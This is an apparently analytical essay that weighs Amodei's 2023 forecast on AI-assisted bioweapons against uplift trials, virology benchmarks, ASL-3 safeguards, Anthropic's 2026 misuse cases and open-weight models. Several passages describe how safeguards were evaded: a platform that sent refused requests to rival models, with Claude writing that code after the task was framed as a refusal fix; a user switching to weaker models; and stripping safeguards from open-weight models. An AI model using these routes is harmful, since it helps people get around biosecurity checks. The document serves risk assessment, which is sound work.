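The gain in completeness may also be partly an illusion, because LLMs write long, detailed answers, whereas a person using the internet may find a detail and not write it down. OpenAI itself raised this possibility, and it applies to every trial in which experts mark written work.

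Amodei's argument depended on there being steps that people could not learn from Google. OpenAI's most awkward finding for him was that dangerous information was easier to find online than the company had expected, with detailed methods and troubleshooting advice "just a quick internet search away". OpenAI thought that getting access to a laboratory, or the expertise to use one, was more likely to be the main obstacle.

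OpenAI's five tasks may not have included the steps Amodei had in mind, so this doesn't refute him. Very few participants scored nine or ten on any task after the first, so even if the information was online, people rarely put all of it together in the roughly half an hour they spent on each task. That fits with how Amodei also described the missing steps, as knowledge scattered across many sources.

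Gryphon, Casagrande's firm, wrote the tasks and marked the answers for OpenAI. It had also red-teamed Claude for Anthropic and supplied two of the eight experts who marked the plans for RAND. These early studies therefore drew on the judgement of some of the same people.

Both trials tested models from 2023 that developers have long since replaced. The results are therefore better evidence of what AI could do around the time of Amodei's forecast than of whether the forecast came true.

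### Anthropic's small trials

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory experiment in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. The company concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. With only eight participants doing fairly basic work, the experiment can't support a much stronger conclusion.

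In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* reported small experiments in which employees and outside participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who used Claude seemed to do better than those who had only the internet, but even the best plan written with Claude contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. The company concluded that its models could not "reliably guide a novice malicious actor" through the key practical steps.

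That September, Anthropic published a post about trials with the Claude 4 models, which it had released in May. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, which biodefence experts then marked. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, got "much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic didn't state in the text of the post how many people took part or how large the difference was.

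Anthropic compared its trial's result favourably with RAND's and attributed the difference to better models. They probably explain much of it, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards that frustrated RAND's teams. The two trials used different tasks and marking schemes, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference came from the models.

Because of these results, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It described this as a precaution and did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. The model's help reduced critical mistakes but was far from eliminating them, whereas Amodei had forecast that models would fill in *all* the missing steps.

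### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest trial in a real laboratory began on 26 June 2025, almost two years after the hearing and shortly before the period in Amodei's forecast was due to start. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Anthropic helped fund it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates. About half studied a biological science, and about a third studied another science, engineering or mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

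Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using LLMs, but no instruction in biology. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and participants had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not email friends or post questions on forums.

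The LLM group had the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not pick a more favorable one later.

The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three "core" tasks together imitated the main stages of making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates.

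| Task | LLMs and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with LLMs and five without completed the core tasks, so the best AI models of mid-2025 showed no benefit on the trial's main measure.

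This surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters the researchers had surveyed beforehand. On average, they had expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors wrote that several people had since lowered their estimates of the current risk.

### How much the trial could have missed

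Nine successes among 153 people are too few for a precise answer. The results are compatible with LLMs cutting a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by three quarters or making it 2.6 times as high. One or two more successes could have changed which group did better.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if LLMs doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. Even if LLMs tripled the odds, such a trial would miss the effect about a quarter of the time. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

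Other results suggest that the models did help a little. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest for growing cells, which they completed about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. That difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The second comparison is less reliable because leaving out the other participants meant the groups were no longer fully random.

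Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

They also divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps came in sequence and a group that got more people through the first step had an advantage on all the later ones. Still, it suggests that LLMs helped people begin, which could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

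### Tacit knowledge in the laboratory

The trial also tested the belief that biology is too hard to learn without a teacher. Growing cells seemed likely to confirm this belief, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep their work sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of the 76 novices who had only the internet grew cells successfully, far more than the researchers had expected. Anthropic's smaller pilot had also suggested that novices could learn without a teacher.

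About one in 15 of that group also completed all three core tasks without AI. This is evidence against relying on the difficulty of laboratory work to keep people safe, although the virus was harmless and the laboratory was fully equipped. It also weakens the case that AI would determine whether someone succeeds.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. This supports part of the argument about tacit knowledge, but the knowledge is still accessible because anyone can watch the videos.

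Over the eight weeks, people in the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users. That may mean the models helped little, or that people who were struggling asked more questions. Two fifths of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although a model might give better advice about a failed experiment if given a picture of it.

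The models' worst failure was in a step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Before assembling the DNA, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces they needed, and the LLMs often got this wrong.

### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND used the LLM group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to report how often that mistake had mattered. The original analysis had credited 56 of the 77 people with requesting the right materials. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so most seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

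Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Others had chosen an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had made choices in their final attempt that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied.

The LLM group still did no better than the internet group, but bad advice now explains some failures that people might have blamed on poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better, which matters because novices often write them.

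If all 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials had made workable choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 members (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. But the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest, so 41% is likely too high for everyone else.

The reanalysis can't show that 2026 models would provide this uplift, because it did not have novices use a newer model. Correct advice is useful only if people ask for it, recognise it and follow it. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded only that future trials "could find greater uplift". The reanalysis supports the argument by Jia and colleagues that inexperience is a weak barrier, but the two pieces aren't fully independent, because both came from SecureBio and they share an author.

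### Novices at a computer

A trial published in the same month as the Active Site results had a very different main result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some were test questions, while others required programming and took up to 13 hours. People with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87.

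On three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores, novices with LLMs beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, and might have done better with more time.

The LLMs often scored higher alone than the novices using them. The novices must sometimes have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use the models, even if the models stay the same.

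People can also improve by a large multiple and still have little skill. The critical blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives average accuracy as 5% without LLMs and 17% with them. If those figures are right, people with LLMs still got most of the questions wrong.

The design had other weaknesses. Ten participants with no scientific background answered most of the test questions, switching between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long task. Some participants had experience testing language models. A few found questions from two of the tests online, so the researchers stopped using one of those tests early. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, but they make the exact figure uncertain.

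### Why written and laboratory results disagree

Both trials used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap between them. Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4 in the planning trial that showed a clear benefit. People with roughly the same AI systems did much better on written tasks but hardly any better in the laboratory.

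Part of the reason is that an LLM can do most of a written task itself. Participants can copy its answer and get credit even if they don't understand it. In a laboratory they have to turn the answer into something that works, and a small mistake that would lose them a mark on a written test can ruin a week of work. Written trials also tend to give partial credit, while the main measure at Active Site gave none.

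Unreliability explains the LLMs' results better than the idea that they are good at thinking and bad at helping with physical work. At Active Site, they helped most with growing cells, a hands-on task, and failed at a problem that people could have solved at a desk. They gave good instructions for common procedures, for which the internet has many examples, but made mistakes when they had to work with the particular materials in front of the participant.

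Amodei said in 2023 that the models' tendency to make things up was what kept people safe. Two years later, unreliable answers were still holding novices back. If the 2026 models are largely free of this problem, the protection he described is disappearing, but only another laboratory trial could show how much difference that makes.

Larger trials would make moderate effects easier to detect, but effects on rare outcomes would still be hard to detect. Suppose LLMs raised a novice's chance of completing some very hard project from one in 1,000 to one in 100. That tenfold rise would be extremely important if many people tried. Yet in a group of 77 people with LLMs, there would be a 46% chance that nobody succeeded, and the trial would probably find no difference. Averages are also a poor guide to what an unusually capable or determined person could do, and one such person may be enough to carry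 out an attack.

### What harmless tasks leave out

Researchers can't ethically ask novices to make a weapon, so they use safe tasks that require similar skills. The virus in the Active Site trial was easier to make than influenza and can't reproduce by itself. Participants did the core tasks separately, not as one combined project. They didn't have to find a laboratory, obtain controlled materials, avoid the police or protect themselves from a dangerous pathogen. The trial covered none of the later stages of preparing and using a weapon. For these reasons, succeeding in the trial is much easier than carrying out a successful attack.

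In other ways the trial was harder than a real attack, because a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at night, get help from other people and spend months learning to use the models. METR therefore says nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate AI's real-world effects.

The choice of tasks may also hide the effect that worried Amodei most. The Active Site procedures are common in legitimate research, and instructions and videos for them are easy to find. If LLMs can supply the missing steps, their advantage over the internet should be larger for those steps than for common laboratory work. If they can't, a trial on common work may make them look more useful to an attacker than they are. Testing whether they can would require tasks that researchers have good reason not to give to novices or describe in public.

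None of these laboratory trials measured how much AI helps people who already have substantial laboratory training. Such people need less help than novices and are better at spotting wrong answers. METR calls for researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, but expects these studies to be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

Trials also have trouble keeping up with new AI models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR's account proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. If a trial found a danger, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use, but not on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

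## Benchmarks, safeguards and misuse in 2025 and 2026

Laboratory trials take too long to run on every new model, so AI companies rely heavily on written tests that a model can take by itself. Before Amodei's forecast window opened in July 2025, Claude was outscoring specialists on a difficult virology test, and Anthropic had adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

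### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had gone within a year from scoring below world-class virologists to comfortably outscoring them. Anthropic pointed out that September that the virologists had answered questions in their own specialities.

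In 2023, Amodei's example of a missing step was knowing what to change after a procedure fails. Less than two years later, Claude could answer written questions of that kind better than specialists could. His forecast was right on this narrow point, though the capability arrived slightly sooner than he predicted.

Scores on the test look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and anyone who misses a correct statement or picks a wrong one gets no credit for the question. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions in the July 2026 version, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Someone who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time would get about 21% of six-statement questions right. At 90%, the score would be 53%. A model can therefore more than double the experts' score by being somewhat more accurate on each statement.

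The test also leaves out much of the work a novice would have to do. Its questions describe the problem clearly, include the relevant details, and list the possible answers. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to report, and then carry out the advice. The novices in the Active Site trial had access to Claude Opus 4 and other leading models, but still did no better than the internet group on the trial's main measure.

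Claude's knowledge was also uneven. In March 2025 it beat experts on questions about one routine DNA technique but did worse than them at interpreting scientific figures, which matters if the only evidence of a failed experiment is an image. Expert red teams disagreed about how worrying the model was. Some saw improvement in its knowledge of weapons, while others thought its plans contained too many critical mistakes to work.

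### ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said it released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the older ASL-2 standard.

Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections. Its policy requires them unless the company can establish that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. Anthropic had done that for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but couldn't for Opus 4. It therefore applied the protections as a precaution, which was roughly what Amodei had asked for in 2023, when he wanted controls in place before the danger appeared.

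The protections are meant only to stop Claude from giving someone extended help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what the person could do without an LLM. Anthropic was most worried about "universal" jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a long series of dangerous questions. It did not try to block every alarming fact, since many are easy to find elsewhere. This follows from Amodei's view that the danger comes from putting many steps together.

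Classifiers check users' questions and Claude's answers, and can interrupt an answer. Anthropic also monitors conversations afterwards, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and uses what it learns to retrain the classifiers. It admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions and that people would find new jailbreaks.

ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One is two-party authorisation, which Anthropic had proposed to the government on the day of the hearing. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the model. The model's files are so large that copying them at that speed would take a long time, which gives the company a better chance of noticing the theft.

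Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. In 2023 Amodei said that a state determined to steal Claude would succeed, and Anthropic did not promise that ASL-3 would change that.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. Instead it extended them to several later models. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the classifiers accounted for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. He worried that companies could save money by dropping their classifiers, since no law required them, and some companies had never had any.

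### Other companies and the models of 2026

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology under its safety framework. It did not have definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The next month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level in its tests of whether a model can help with such weapons. None of the three companies said it had shown that a novice could succeed with its model.

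Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests the model answered. Refusals probably aren't random, so the model may always refuse some requests and always answer others. If they were random, someone who asked 35 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. The figure also doesn't show how useful the answers were.

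By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The first was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons of this kind. The second concerned new weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the first threshold, in the system card (the safety report it publishes with a model) from that spring. The model could save even experts a substantial amount of time and was good at combining knowledge from different fields. After restricting access and strengthening its classifiers, Anthropic still considered the risk of a catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

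This is the closest any developer's assessment has come to confirming Amodei's forecast, and it came within his window of July 2025 to July 2026. But the threshold is significantly helping someone, which is a lower standard than filling in all the missing steps, and it also covers chemical weapons. Anthropic was also assessing its own product.

The company has also become more concerned about trained scientists. In September 2026 it wrote that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could no longer say that of its newest models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a much wider range of biological questions, including many that legitimate researchers ask.

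### The September 2026 threat report

That statement appeared on 10 September 2026 in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it concerns hacking, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. The biological part contains five case studies. Anthropic believed that no private company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

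All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more dangerous, which can help in developing both vaccines and weapons. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't sell Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations, and when Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the code for redirecting biology questions, because the operator described the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back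 within days.

A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how a bird virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's more capable models blocked such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical.

A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in an hour, for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences.

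The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. Both researchers described largely medical goals, and Claude helped them with little interruption. Anthropic had built its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass casualties, so they didn't cover this work. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

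Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. It wrote that most were "ordinary civilian science", though some had notable potential for misuse. It didn't say how many had that potential.

The company said its cases were not evidence that Claude was about to contribute to a biological attack. They also provide little evidence about Amodei's forecast. He worried that many more people would become able to carry out an attack, but the people in these cases were trained scientists, several of whom had laboratories and state support. They could already do most of the work, and Claude mainly made it faster.

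The cases are more informative about the condition in his written testimony. The classifiers worked in the first two, but the users then switched to a weaker version of Claude or to another company's model. A safeguard on one model does much less good if users can easily switch to a similar model without it. In the other three cases, the safeguards didn't apply, because nobody could tell from the request alone whether the work was medical or military. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it had checked.

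### How outsiders read the report

Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed the report before its release and called its findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His early access is an improvement on 2023, when only a small circle could comment on Anthropic's evidence, though reviewing a finished report is a weaker check than reviewing the conversations behind it.

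Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quoted Anthropic's statement that the cases did not show an imminent threat. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needed to know that someone was reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* made a stronger claim in its headline than Anthropic made in its report. As in 2023, the qualifications were in the text below the headline. The article quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who said nobody was announcing a wish to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way".

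Anthropic had its own interests in publishing the report. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the Associated Press noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days earlier. Anthropic's report also helps justify checking users' identities and keeping records of their conversations, which some customers dislike. These interests don't make the cases of misuse untrue, but nobody outside Anthropic can see the accounts to check them.

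Other experts shared the general worry. Bettelheim and Owens cited a survey that month by the Institute for Security and Technology, in which 70% of more than 100 national security specialists thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The 70% includes both people who thought AI already increased the risk and people who expected it to within the same timeframe Amodei had given three years before, so it doesn't show which view was more common.

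### No known attack

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack in which AI helped the attacker. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that people had already used LLMs in attacks, "just not with biology". Anthropic did not report an AI-assisted biological attack in September, and The New York Times wrote that examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an article about open-weight models, notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. Attacks of this kind were extremely rare before AI. Even if AI had raised the chance of one to 5% a year, which would be a terrible change, there would still be an 86% chance of three years without an attack. A failed attempt might also never become public, and a company can't monitor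 someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

The absence of attacks counts against the spoken testimony if it is read as predicting that attacks would be common by now. It is much weaker evidence about the written forecast, which concerned what people would be able to do.

### Open-weight models

Amodei warned senators in 2023 about future open-weight models. By August 2025, such models scored close to the best closed ones on at least one relevant test. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The best models of either kind were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

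In November 2026 Reflection AI, an American company, published results for 13 models, including Beam, its first open-weight model. The table shows Beam's score and the best score among the 13 on each of four tests that SecureBio developed.

| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |
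| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |

The human figures in the last three rows slightly overstate the experts' performance, because SecureBio says only that they are above the experts' median or average score. Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the test about human pathogens. So anyone with the necessary hardware can now download a model that outscores specialists on questions about the practical problems of this work.

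These are still written tests, and Reflection AI said that the virology test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. The models were less reliable on a harder task, getting simulated orders past software that screens DNA purchases. The best model averaged 46% of the marks.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the highest virology score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. CAISI added that people can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they run themselves, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

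A user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further on harmful material, undoing its safety training, or deleting the parts of the software that block dangerous requests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Classifiers like Anthropic's don't help, because the user controls the computer and can leave them out.

A more promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which developers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models with ordinary safety training. This doesn't protect against open-weight models already released, and it works only if every developer of a capable open model does it.

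Some knowledge may also leak from closed models. In its September report, Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Alibaba, of secretly collecting millions of Claude's answers to train their own models. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the answers were about biology, because it picked up Claude's general reasoning. It would not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain about this, but the result is plausible because better reasoning also helps with biology.

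Reflection AI concluded that Beam would have only a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons, based partly on a comparison with other open models. Most of them scored higher than Beam on two of the four knowledge tests, but Beam tied for third on virology and came first on human pathogens. Comparing each new model with its predecessors is sensible when deciding whether to release it, but if every model adds only a little to what people can already download, each release can look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing.

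The Singapore Consensus puts open models several months behind closed ones. If the gap is similar in biology, and if Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview, models of similar ability could be available for download around the end of 2026. That would be slightly after Amodei's window of two to three years but within the wider dates he gave Hawley. His written forecast assumed that appropriate safeguards were not in place, and open models mostly lack them.

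### Amodei's later judgement

Amodei discussed biological weapons at length again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words published on 26 January 2026, halfway through the window he had given the Senate. Fortune (2026) noted that his warning was not new. He did not revisit that window, but he described how he thought the argument with sceptics had gone.

Amodei wrote that sceptics in 2023 said everything an attacker needed was already on Google. He thought this had never been true, and that by the end of that year LLMs were "clearly" providing information on some steps that Google could not. He cited no evidence for this. The RAND and OpenAI trials of models from 2023 found no statistically significant benefit, though they may not have tested the steps he had in mind.

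According to Amodei, the sceptics then "retreated" to the objection that LLMs couldn't help with a weapon from beginning to end. But this objection addresses his original claim more directly than the one about Google did, because he had forecast that models could fill in *all* the missing steps.

Amodei cited Anthropic's own measurements in reply. He wrote that by mid-2025, LLMs might have been "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The Active Site trial, which used models from the same period, did not find a doubling, but its results don't rule one out. Anthropic's written trials gave his view more support, and he may have been relying on those.

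Amodei also cited a historical example to support his belief that a lack of expertise protects people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, had also tried to make biological weapons. One of its senior members had trained in virology, but by Amodei's account even he lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. The example supports the idea that missing knowledge can stop a determined group. But because the cult also lacked resources, the example doesn't show how much the cult would have gained from better advice.

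In January 2026, halfway through the window, Amodei was concerned that LLMs were approaching the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon, or "may already have reached" it. He also thought they were probably getting close to the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process.

He didn't say so in June either, when he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking. This is surprising because Anthropic had already judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for helping people make known weapons. Amodei didn't explain the difference. He may have meant that the model had the ability but Anthropic's safeguards were keeping the risk low. If so, he thought the company was meeting the condition in his written forecast, at least for Claude.
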